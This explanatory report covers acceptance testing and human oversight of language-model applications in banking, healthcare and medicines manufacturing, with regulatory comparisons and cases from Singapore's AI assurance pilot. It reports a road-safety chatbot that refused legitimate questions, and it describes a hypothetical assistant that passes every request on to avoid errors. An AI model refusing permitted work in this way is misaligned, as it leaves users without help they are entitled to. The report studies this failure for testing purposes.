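# Acceptance Testing and Human Oversight of AI-Driven Decisions in Regulated Industries

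## What acceptance testing is and why generated answers strain it

In user acceptance testing, the people who will use a system, or their representatives, judge whether it does their work well enough for release. This has long been a normal step before a company's staff depend on newly bought software, such as a payroll or lending system. Banks, insurers, hospitals and drug makers now face the same decision about software that contains a language model, a program that writes text. The text may be a summary of a patient's record or a draft decision on a loan. The organisation that uses it, called the deployer to distinguish it from the company that built the model, answers to a regulator for the result.

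A deployer's staff can use much of ordinary acceptance testing, such as writing down what counts as good enough before anyone looks at the results. But they cannot simply adopt its central step, in which a tester compares the system's output with a known right answer.

### Acceptance testing in ordinary software

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) writes the syllabuses for a widely held family of tester certificates. Its *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024) describes five levels of testing. Developers test single components, normally in their own development environment, and then the connections between components. System testing checks the whole product's behaviour against its specification, and system integration testing checks its links to other systems and outside services. Acceptance testing checks whether the system meets the business need and is ready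 to deploy, and ideally the intended users do it. A lending program can match its specification and still fail acceptance testing if the specification omitted a field for a second borrower and half the bank's mortgages have two borrowers.

Acceptance testing starts from acceptance criteria, which are conditions, written down before testing, that the system must meet before release. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Specialist Syllabus Foundation Level Acceptance Testing* (2019) describes a criterion as a measurable statement, either true or false, that business analysts and testers write together. Testers then turn each criterion into test cases. A test script sets out the steps of a case and the expected result, often in the form "given" a situation, "when" someone does something, "then" this happens. For example, given a loan with 24 monthly payments left, when a clerk enters a three-month deferral,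 then the final payment date moves three months later. A tester follows the script and marks a pass or a fail. Because the form is so rigid, a program can often run the check and score the system without a person judging the answer. Such a check is called an automated test.

ISTQB also recommends looser sessions in which the testers are subject-matter experts, such as clinicians or credit officers, who may never have seen the product before. They learn the system, invent tests as they go and interpret the results. The same syllabus warns that where criteria are vague, testers fill the gaps with their own assumptions about what the business wants, and the tests may then be invalid. This warning matters more for language models than it did for payroll software.

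*System Acceptance Testing*, published by FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, describes acceptance testing for AI systems. Business owners, end users and developers agree the acceptance criteria with colleagues from operations, risk, compliance and information security. Users or their representatives help run the test cases in an environment as close as possible to the live one, and the team keeps evidence for each case, such as logs and screenshots. The team fixes serious defects and tests again. Then the business owner, and where appropriate someone like the head of risk, signs a document confirming that the system met its criteria and recording the risks and limitations they have accepted.

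A sign-off is a judgement about a system before release, based on cases that testers chose. Monitoring after release covers cases that come from customers and patients, for which nobody has written an expected result. This difference is tolerable with ordinary software because the program behaves the same way unless someone changes it or its surroundings, and regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something else, cover much of the remaining risk.

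### The missing expected result

All of this depends on the "then" line of the script. That line serves as the test oracle, the part of a test that determines whether a result is correct. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) states that "a test is only as good as its oracle." The oracle for the final payment date is trivial, since anyone with a calendar can supply it. Researchers studied programs without a convenient oracle well before language models were in wide use, but such programs now write letters to bank customers.

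A language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and then writes by choosing one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It works from a prompt, which usually contains standing instructions, the user's question and any material that the software attaches. The same prompt can produce different answers, partly because the choice of each word normally involves some chance. A model's training will not have covered a hospital's current protocols or yesterday's entry in a customer's file, so many deployers add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in documents and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from.

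When a system generates its answers, exact comparison with an expected output can reject good answers. Two letters can grant the same deferral on the same terms without sharing a sentence. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) attributes the problem to the open-ended output of LLM applications, where one input may have several valid outputs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in such systems as often "distributional rather than point-valued". This means the tester has to ask how often the system's answers are acceptable, which a single passing result does little to show.

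FINOS therefore concludes that testers should check that a response contains or excludes certain information, and should expect to accept a pass rate below 100 per cent. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) likewise describes criteria for AI systems as often statistical or based on a threshold, such as 95 per cent accuracy for an image recognition system. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) goes further and describes strict deterministic checks on these applications as nearly impossible. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an ordinary automated test can check that a deferral letter gives the correct new payment date, even though the letter has no single correct wording.

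Wrong answers that look right are the harder part of the problem. A 290-bed general hospital in Japan used AI to help write discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients, and *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, meaning statements that the patient's record did not support. Six were fabrications, such as illnesses the patient did not have. Twelve were what the study calls contextual, typically an earlier or interim assessment value given as the current one. The evaluators rated about 42 per cent of those twelve as major. Nineteen errors at one hospital are too few to give reliable proportions. But an automated test that only checks whether a number appears in the record will pass a summary with an outdated value, because that value is in the record.

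Omissions are harder to detect because they leave nothing on the page to check. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) therefore counts an answer as an error if it leaves out a critical fact that a competent expert would consider necessary for the task. Applying this definition requires expert judgment, so testers usually compare the system's answers against reference answers that experts have approved in advance. This partly restores the oracle, but only for the cases someone thought to write, and the reference answers are only as good as the experts' understanding of each case.

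### Testing the application and not the model alone

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 requests a month from customers who want to defer loan repayments, and uses an assistant built on a language model to draft the decisions. For each request, the software looks up the customer's account record and the relevant pages of the bank's policy, and puts them in a prompt with the customer's message and the bank's standing instructions. The model drafts a decision to grant the request, refuse it or pass it to a specialist team, with reasons and a letter to the customer. A staff member checks every draft, changes it where necessary and sends the decision. If one draft in fifty is wrong, the model produces forty wrong drafts a month, and any error that staff miss reaches the customer.

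Suppose a customer who has lost a job asks to defer payments for three months. The model's draft grants the request, quotes the policy accurately and gets the dates right. But the bank allows only one deferral in any twelve months, and this customer had one in the spring, recorded in a scanned letter that the lookup did not fetch. Someone who tested the model alone, with the complete file in the prompt, might well find no fault. The fix may be to change the lookup, to instruct the model to draft nothing until the deferral history is present, or to change the screen on which staff see the draft.

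*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that no financial institution should approve a system for production on benchmark scores alone. The paper comes from Prometeia, a firm with experience of validating such applications for financial institutions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which people use to compare models. Besides the model, a deployed application has parts that take in documents, search them, build the prompt, process the output and pass difficult cases to a person. A failure in any of these can produce a wrong answer even with a strong model. Public benchmarks may also have little to do with an institution's own products and policies. And a newer model can score higher on a benchmark while changing when the system refuses a request or how it cites its sources.

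They instead want evidence on the whole application, covering its data, design, performance, governance and technical implementation, to support approval, conditional approval or rejection. This position paper does not count how often systems with high benchmark scores later fail in banks, and the firm works in the field it recommends. The argument does not depend on such a count, because a benchmark does not contain the invented bank's twelve-month rule or its scanned letters, so a benchmark score cannot show whether the assistant handles them.

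The choice of model still matters. A better model might flag that the deferral history is missing where a weaker one drafts an approval, and Payzun and colleagues see a role for benchmarks in comparing models and screening them at the start. But only a test of the bank's own setup, with its prompt and its documents, can show whether the flag appears there.

The application also includes the staff who use it. Two banks could run identical software and still send out very different numbers of wrong decisions if one gives reviewers ten minutes per draft and the other gives them forty seconds.

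A sign-off on the whole system can also quickly become outdated. Zhou points out that providers release new model versions and that the documents behind the retrieval step change, so behaviour can shift even when nobody has touched the host application's code. Under ISTQB's AI syllabus, an updated model with fixed behaviour typically counts as a new system and needs to be tested again.

### Context gaps

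The missed deferral is an example of a context gap, a failure that happens because the system lacks or ignores a fact about the local rules, the user, the workflow or the individual case. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, from Marinka Zitnik's group at Harvard Medical School, uses a closely related term, contextual errors, for outputs that appear plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the situation. *Harvard researchers highlight contextual risks in medical AI systems*, a Digital Watch news report on that work, lists medical specialty, geography and patients' socioeconomic circumstances among the facts that models overlook.

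The most familiar problem is an answer that breaks local rules. According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, an answer that appears reasonable may conflict with the hospital's own triage process or its formulary, the list of drugs its doctors may prescribe. For example, a model might recommend a standard drug that the hospital restricts.

A gap about the user arises when an answer suits someone other than its reader. Huo and colleagues note that an acceptable answer for a product manager may differ from one for a technical lead. At the invented bank, a letter might explain accrued interest in terms any credit officer would follow but leave the customer believing that the deferred payments are cancelled.

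The workflow is the series of steps the answer has to fit into. The emergency medicine review mentions escalation pathways and documentation requirements as parts of it. A handover note can have every clinical fact right and still delay a transfer because it omits an entry that the receiving ward requires.

Facts about the individual case are perhaps the hardest to test for, because a general rule gives an answer that is right for most people. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, an ophthalmology study, gives the example of a glaucoma patient who does not reliably keep to treatment and is scheduled for review in six months instead of three. The example is a warning about errors that could pass a first check; most of the discrepancies the study found were obvious.

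The kinds overlap. The missed deferral combined a local rule with a fact about one customer, and either alone would have been harmless. Telling the kinds apart is still useful because different people can spot them. A compliance officer will recognise a breach of policy on sight but may not know that the receiving team needs a particular form. An automated test catches a context gap only if somebody has already put the missing fact into the test case or its scoring rule, so a system can pass every such test and still fail in its first week of use.

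### The order of the checks

Before running the system, the deployer's staff write acceptance criteria, within the duties that regulators set, and build test cases from those criteria. They run each case several times to measure run-to-run variation, the differences between a system's answers to the same input. Subject-matter experts grade the answers, often with help from an LLM judge, a language model that grades an AI system's answers. People who do the work every day then try the system on realistic tasks. If the results meet the criteria, the deployer can start a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output, and then a pilot, in which it handles a small share of real decisions. Once the system is in full use, staff review individual drafts before they take effect, as at the invented bank. Other staff monitor the live answers for drift, a change in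 the system's behaviour or inputs over time. They add the faults they find to the test cases, and testers rerun the set whenever the model, the prompt or the documents change.

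## What regulators require of testing and oversight

A deployer's acceptance criteria must meet its regulator's requirements, which may specify what the system has to achieve, who has to watch it, or which models the deployer may not use. These requirements differ widely across UK financial regulation, the EU's AI Act, US guidance to banks on models, and EU rules for making medicines. In early December 2026, only the UK duties were both in force and clearly applicable to a language model that drafts decisions. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, and its text on AI in medicines manufacturing is still a draft. The US agencies have excluded generative AI (models that produce text or images) from their guidance.

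### The four regimes and their legal force

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA does not intend to write AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage the risks under their existing duties. One of these, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under another, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms give named senior people responsibility for parts of the business, and the FCA can take action against any of them who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

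In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice. The examples come from supervision, contact with the industry and the regulator's AI Lab, which includes a scheme called AI Live Testing. *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins published on LawFuel, groups the guidance under the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running). The examples interpret existing duties and add no new ones.

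On 24 November the FCA addressed agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps, such as comparing accounts and moving savings, with little human direction. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the warning that firms must communicate transparently. The invented bank's deferral assistant would be closer to agentic AI if it sent the letters itself.

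The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses. These include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The duties were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary technical standards before the duties begin.

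The high-risk rules also exempt systems already in service on the relevant date until their design changes significantly. If a bank's supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, whether and when the rules apply will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

The deferral assistant may not be high-risk. The Act's list covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness. An assistant that assesses how likely a customer is to repay probably does this, but one that only checks whether the customer meets the conditions for a payment break may not.

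US banks have had detailed guidance on models since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. It covered quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and asked banks to validate them with some independence from the people who built them. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents withdrawn at the same time, including 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

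The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The deferral assistant would probably have been excluded anyway, since a letter is not a quantitative estimate. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations on risk management and governance still apply to generative and agentic AI, and that the agencies plan a request for information on how banks use them.

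Companies that make medicines for the EU follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules meant to ensure that every batch has the required quality. In July 2025 EU regulators opened a consultation on a draft Annex 22 to these rules, on AI. According to PharmTech (2026), the draft covers only models that learned from data, stay frozen during use, and are deterministic, meaning that identical inputs produce identical outputs. The draft states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications," which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a technology company's guide updated on 19 October, still treats the text as an unadopted draft.

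The nearest US counterpart is the guidance on computer software assurance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in September 2025. It covers software that medical device makers use in production and in their quality systems. It does not apply to drug makers, but they can borrow its reasoning.

### Testing before use

The UK duties set no test method or pass mark, so a firm must choose its own tests and be able to defend them. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* advises firms to be ready to show what approvals they obtained before deployment and how they considered customer outcomes. It would not be enough for a bank to show that 98 per cent of its draft letters quote the deferral policy correctly if customers in financial difficulty cannot tell from the letter that interest keeps building up.

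The FCA also launched a wider inquiry in January 2026, the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime will stay as they are, though the law firm expects clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. Freshfields (2026) infers from the review that firms need controls throughout a system's life, including data quality, testing before deployment and monitoring. It also concludes that better models increase the need for controls. That follows if firms give better models more of the work, as the review expects, but it does not obviously follow for a bank that uses a better model for the same task.

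The AI Act makes the provider responsible for most of the testing. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 26 does not require deployers to run an acceptance test, but they must follow the provider's instructions and, where they control the input data, make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. A deployer whose lookup regularly misses scanned letters about earlier deferrals would arguably breach the input data duty. A bank that builds its own assistant on a bought model may also be the provider of the finished system, and would then have both sets of duties.

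SR 26-2 describes validation more fully, though for other kinds of model. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need forces them to start earlier, sound practice is to limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Validators examine the design, data and assumptions, and compare the model's outputs with later outcomes. This comparison works well for a model that predicts default, because the bank eventually learns who defaulted. But no later event shows whether a refusal letter gave the right reasons, so a bank that applied this method to its assistant would need experts to judge a sample of letters.

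According to the same guidance, similar models can carry different risks at different banks, and a sound and accurate model is still risky if a bank misapplies it. This supports Payzun and colleagues' case for testing each institution's own application.

Draft Annex 22 is more specific about testing. An expert in the manufacturing process helps define the intended use and the acceptance criteria before testing starts, and the test data must be independent of the training data. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. None of the three financial and general regimes sets such a clear benchmark. Manufacturers can apply it only if they have measured how often their current process goes wrong, and they may never have done so for a task like reading inspection reports.

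Under the FDA's software guidance, a manufacturer first determines what the software is for and whether its failure could foreseeably compromise the safety of a device. If it could, more rigorous methods are appropriate, such as scripted tests with expected results. Otherwise, unscripted testing may be enough. A tool that sorts training records therefore needs far less evidence than one that decides whether a part passes inspection, even if both run on the same model.

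### Who must be able to intervene

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should raise doubt. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

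Neither article sets a minimum time per case. The bank that gives its reviewers forty seconds a draft could point to a working override button and a training certificate as evidence of compliance. A supervisor might still answer that reviewers can't exercise authority over a file they have no time to open, but that argument would depend on what "effectively" and "support" mean. The Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but regulators have doubts about how well such review works.

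UK financial rules place accountability first on the manager responsible for the process, and do not require a person to approve every decision. Data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention in significant decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. The bank's practice of having staff check every draft therefore goes further than the FCA requires, provided the staff actually check.

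SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis of a model by objective experts who have the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The reviewer under Article 14, by contrast, challenges a single output. A bank needs both, because a reviewer who corrects the same missing deferral history twenty times a month protects twenty customers, but the fault remains unless the reviewer can report it to someone who can change the lookup.

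Draft Annex 22 allows human review to substitute for some testing. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because an operator will make the final decision, it must keep records of that process, and depending on the risk, the operator may have to review every output. These requirements are a sensible way to stop a company from counting the same human check both as a reason to test less and as a reason to trust the result, but they rely on the operator to catch what the tests would have caught.

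### Records and monitoring after release

The regimes agree more closely on what happens after release. The UK entries in the table follow Kennedys' interpretation, and the US entries apply to conventional models.

| Regime | What the organisation records | What it watches afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK finance | Who owns the process, approvals before deployment, controls on changes | Bias, drift, errors, outages and harm to customers |
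| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, which deployers keep for at least six months | Operation against the provider's instructions; deployers suspend use if they suspect a serious risk and report serious incidents |
| US bank models | An inventory of models, their limitations, and responses to recommendations | Performance as products, clients, data and markets change |
| EU medicines manufacturing (draft) | Intended use, acceptance criteria, test plans and results | Performance, and whether new inputs still resemble the tested ones |

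The choice of records matters more for a language model than for ordinary software because the model's output can vary from run to run. If a customer complains about a refusal, an investigator can usually rerun an ordinary program on the old data and see what the clerk saw. With a language model, the bank has to save the draft itself, along with the documents that the lookup fetched, the prompt, the model version and the reviewer's changes. A log showing only that a draft existed at 10.42 and that someone approved it at 10.43 would be little use. Six months is also a short time to keep logs about a loan, although the AI Act has financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires.

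Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) argues that a UK firm could violate the FCA's general principles on skill, care and diligence and on management and control just by failing to monitor its models' outputs. On this reading, the FCA could act without a rule specific to AI. The risk of enforcement is greatest where customers could come to harm.

The FDA's software guidance calls for less documentation than manufacturers have traditionally produced. The record should state the intended use, the risk, the testing done, the problems found and the conclusion, with the date and the name of the person who did the work. It does not need screenshots of every step. The reduction is welcome for software with fixed behaviour, but a team testing a language model would want to keep the outputs too, since it may not be able to reproduce them.

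### Who answers for failure

UK regulation is unusual in seeking to hold a named individual accountable. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) recommends that firms assign clear responsibility for approving each use of AI, managing model and data risk, overseeing outside suppliers and keeping services running. In a 2024 survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, a large proportion of firms said they had someone accountable for AI. Naming that person is easier than doing the job. The manager who signs off the deferral assistant has to rely on evidence about a model that another company built and may change, and it is hard to say in advance what would count as "reasonable steps".

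A firm that buys a model from a supplier remains responsible for it. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA sees a risk in firms relying too heavily on AI suppliers. The US agencies take a similar position on conventional models. A bank has to understand, validate and monitor a vendor's product even if it never sees the code or training data.

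Under the AI Act, providers and deployers each answer to regulators for their own duties, and most breaches of the high-risk rules carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These duties fall on organisations, and the Act has no equivalent of the UK's senior manager. In EU medicines manufacturing, the company is responsible for its process, and a specially qualified person also certifies each batch before it goes on sale. That certification covers the batch whether software or a technician produced the supporting data.

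### Whether answers may vary at all

Of these texts, only the draft Annex 22 rules out systems that can give different outputs for the same input, and only for critical uses. There is a good case for this restriction, because manufacturers validate a process by showing that it works and then repeating it. Varying output weakens that proof and stops an inspector from reproducing a past decision to check it. A company may also struggle to explain why the system rejected a batch on Monday when it would have accepted the same data on Tuesday.

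But a deterministic system can still be wrong. An assistant whose lookup never fetches scanned letters will approve the wrong deferral every time. A deterministic assistant may also answer poorly when a customer phrases the same question slightly differently. The draft also excludes language models by name, so a language model would remain outside its scope even if a company froze it and removed every source of randomness.

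Industry has asked regulators to allow language models even in critical manufacturing uses, under a robust risk-based framework, according to EMA (2026), the European Medicines Agency's notes of a February meeting between the two. Replies to the consultation similarly argued that regulators should judge a system by its intended use, how critical the task is, and the controls around it, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*. The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert evidence, with a closed session for the drafting group, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the exclusion of language models from critical uses.

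The exclusion looks prudent for a model that would decide alone whether a vial is fit for sale, but it is harder to defend for one that drafts a report on a production fault, which two qualified people then compare with the original data. Much depends on how regulators define "critical", and whether they apply the term to the document or to the model's part in producing it.

The AI Act allows variation within limits, since a probabilistic threshold makes sense only if some outputs may fail. Article 15 requires consistent performance in accuracy and robustness, but not identical wording. The UK position is similar in effect. The Mills Review, in the passage Freshfields quotes, lists consistency among the things firms need to control even in capable models. Differences in wording need not matter, but if the bank grants one customer a deferral and refuses another in the same position, it will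 struggle to show that it is delivering good outcomes to both.

SR 26-2 does not address determinism because it excludes generative models. The FDA's guidance focuses on how much harm a wrong output could cause and does not generally require determinism. A manufacturer would have to account for variation in outputs when assessing that harm.

### Principles or specific rules

Principles can cover facts that a regulator cannot know. No rulebook will contain the invented bank's limit of one deferral in twelve months, but a duty to deliver good outcomes covers a customer who is harmed when the bank overlooks that limit. Principles also remain useful longer than detailed rules as technology changes. The Annex 22 exclusion came under review within a year of its publication, and the EU had to postpone its high-risk duties partly because the standards that would explain them were not ready.

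Firms have to guess what will satisfy a supervisor. Latham & Watkins, in the LawFuel commentary, observes that firms welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but found it hard to apply the old ones to new situations. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle writes that the October examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings of supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 firms. A firm may fairly object if it learns the standard only when the regulator finds that it has not met it.

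US banks have a related complaint, but it stems more from a lack of guidance than from a preference for principles. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, SR 26-2 leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, particularly agentic AI, themselves. A bank can apply its old validation practices to its assistant, but it can't be sure the agencies will later consider them adequate.

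Firms disagree about how much detail they want from regulators. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, an industry body's response to the Mills Review, reports that some members would value non-binding worked scenarios, while others want further clarification only where there is evidence of a defined problem. The second group's caution is reasonable because supervisors and compliance departments can come to treat an example as a rule. A firm may then copy the tests in the example when its own customers need different ones.

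Regulators may do better to set specific rules for some subjects and not for others. Most firms have similar needs when it comes to keeping the draft that a reviewer saw, naming the person who can stop the system and retesting after a model change, so specific rules would settle these matters easily. Pass marks and test cases depend on the task and on who bears the harm, so a common pass mark would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. International banks will have to work with a mixture of approaches in any case. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes national approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. An assistant that satisfies a bank's own model policy in New York may still lack the logs or the trained overseer that the bank's Frankfurt branch will need from December 2027.

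## Setting acceptance criteria and building test cases

UK financial rules set no pass mark, and the AI Act requires "probabilistic thresholds" without giving any numbers, so organisations have to set their own thresholds. They must choose which risks matter, turn each into something a tester can measure, and collect test cases with reference answers. They must also decide how many failures are acceptable, ideally before seeing the results.

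### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore has published an unusually detailed record of organisations doing this work. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Canada, Germany and Taiwan. The deployers included Standard Chartered, the drug maker MSD, Changi General Hospital and the bank UOB, which submitted an internal chatbot.

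According to the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, each application had to be live or intended to go live. The testers had to come from outside the deployer and test the whole application, not just the model. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in production, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users. Inaccuracy, including incomplete and unstable answers, was the most commonly listed risk, for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use case were each listed for nine.

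Martin Saerbeck of Aiquris, one of the testing firms, said the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them, while running tests and computing numbers was "the easy part". The participants spent so long on those questions that they had little time left for testing. Most testers used a few hundred cases, although two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours.

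Neither IMDA nor the Foundation asked to see the test results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of what organisations chose to measure and what that required of them, but it can't show how often the applications failed, or whether the tests caught faults that would otherwise have reached a customer or patient. The testing firms also had an interest in presenting their methods well, so their complaints are probably more informative than their praise, although a firm that sells synthetic test data has some reason to emphasise a shortage of real data.

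The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, a total that seems to include the pilot's 17 (AI Verify Foundation, *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*, 2026). The 13 newer cases in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) include legal research, recruitment and a second application from Changi General Hospital, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. IMDA also used the pilot's lessons in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Singapore has since proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on these guidelines (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation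 efforts*).

### Turning a risk into a metric

Participants in the pilot narrowed down their risks in two ways. Standard Chartered and its tester, the consultancy PwC, started from a comprehensive list of AI risks and rated each one for the application. Changi Airport and its testers started from what mattered to the airport and the people its chatbot would affect. The AI Verify Foundation found that the second way was often faster, but noted that the deployer may have to justify its choices afterwards. A bank that expects questions from a supervisor will probably want to start from the comprehensive list, at least so that it can show why it excluded some risks.

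An acceptance criterion has to state how to count a refusal, because unnecessary refusals can look like caution and are easy to miss. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes tests of a public chatbot that gives road safety advice, run by a multinational insurer in the pilot. The testers found that many of the answers they had scored as errors were refusals to answer legitimate questions. Similarly, if the invented bank's deferral assistant passed every request to the specialist team, it would never draft a wrong decision, but it would not save any work.

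AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* describes how PwC chose a metric for each risk in a Standard Chartered application that drafts emails to wealth management clients for relationship managers to review. The application combines the client's data with algorithmic recommendations and the views of the bank's Chief Investment Office. To test accuracy, PwC measured how often drafts contradicted the input data or made claims it did not support. To test robustness, PwC compared drafts generated from identical inputs. For completeness and internal compliance, it listed requirements, such as avoiding promissory language, and measured the percentage that each draft met. An LLM judge did most of the scoring, and experts independently scored a subset of drafts.

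Scoring a draft by the percentage of requirements it meets can hide a serious failure. A draft that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95 per cent, even if the one it fails is the ban on promising a return.

PwC took its lists of requirements from the tool's system prompt, the standing instructions that the bank had written for the model. This is convenient because the prompt already specifies fairly precisely what a draft should contain, but a checklist built this way mainly tests whether the model follows its instructions. If the invented bank's prompt omits the limit of one deferral in twelve months, the checklist will omit it too, and the assistant can pass while breaking the rule. A compliance officer can avoid this by writing the criteria from the policy and then checking the prompt against them.

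AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* describes a longer process used by an internationally active wealth manager. The firm mapped risks to its own AI principles, collected legal and industry requirements for each risk, and worked with its tester, LatticeFlow AI, to turn them into technical and other controls. One check tested whether the system could find known information, first in a small set of relevant documents and then in the full collection. If a system passes the first version but fails the second, the problem is probably in the search, not in how the model interprets the results.

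Ready-made metrics need just as much care, because their names can be ambiguous. "Faithfulness" usually means how well an answer agrees with the material in the prompt. But the AI Verify Foundation warns that one version of the metric measures whether the material supports the answer, while another measures only whether the material contradicts it. For example, a deferral letter might tell the customer that the payment break will not affect their credit record, when the policy pages in the prompt don't mention credit records. The letter would fail the first version and pass the second.

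The stricter meaning is safer for anything a customer might rely on. But it also fails harmless sentences, such as one expressing regret that the customer has lost a job, so testers may want to apply it only to factual claims. Standard Chartered avoids the ambiguity by using two accuracy rates, which count unsupported and contradictory claims separately.

Under either meaning, a faithful answer can be wrong, because the metric does not cover anything the lookup missed, such as the scanned letter about the spring deferral. Testers can catch such errors only by comparing the draft with the complete file.

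### The Changi General Hospital case

Changi General Hospital's application reads colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on tissue samples. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends follow-up according to guidelines from the US Multi-Society Task Force. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains that the hospital wanted to use the tool at scale without having people verify every summary. It had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source metric and wanted to know whether it could trust the scores.

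A general summary metric may give every key fact the same weight. If a summary gets seven of the eight facts right but omits the number of polyps, it still scores 87.5 per cent. Yet the recommendation may depend on that number, and the AI Verify Foundation uses it as an example of a "deal-breaker" that can invalidate the whole score. Making such facts compulsory solves this problem, because a summary without the polyp count then fails however good the rest is.

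The hospital's tester, SoftServe, checked the facts and the recommendation separately. The hospital changed its prompt so the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format, and a script compared each one with the expert-approved value. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as rules in ordinary code, which computed the recommendation that should follow from a given set of facts. The testers could compare this with the application's recommendation and with the experts'.

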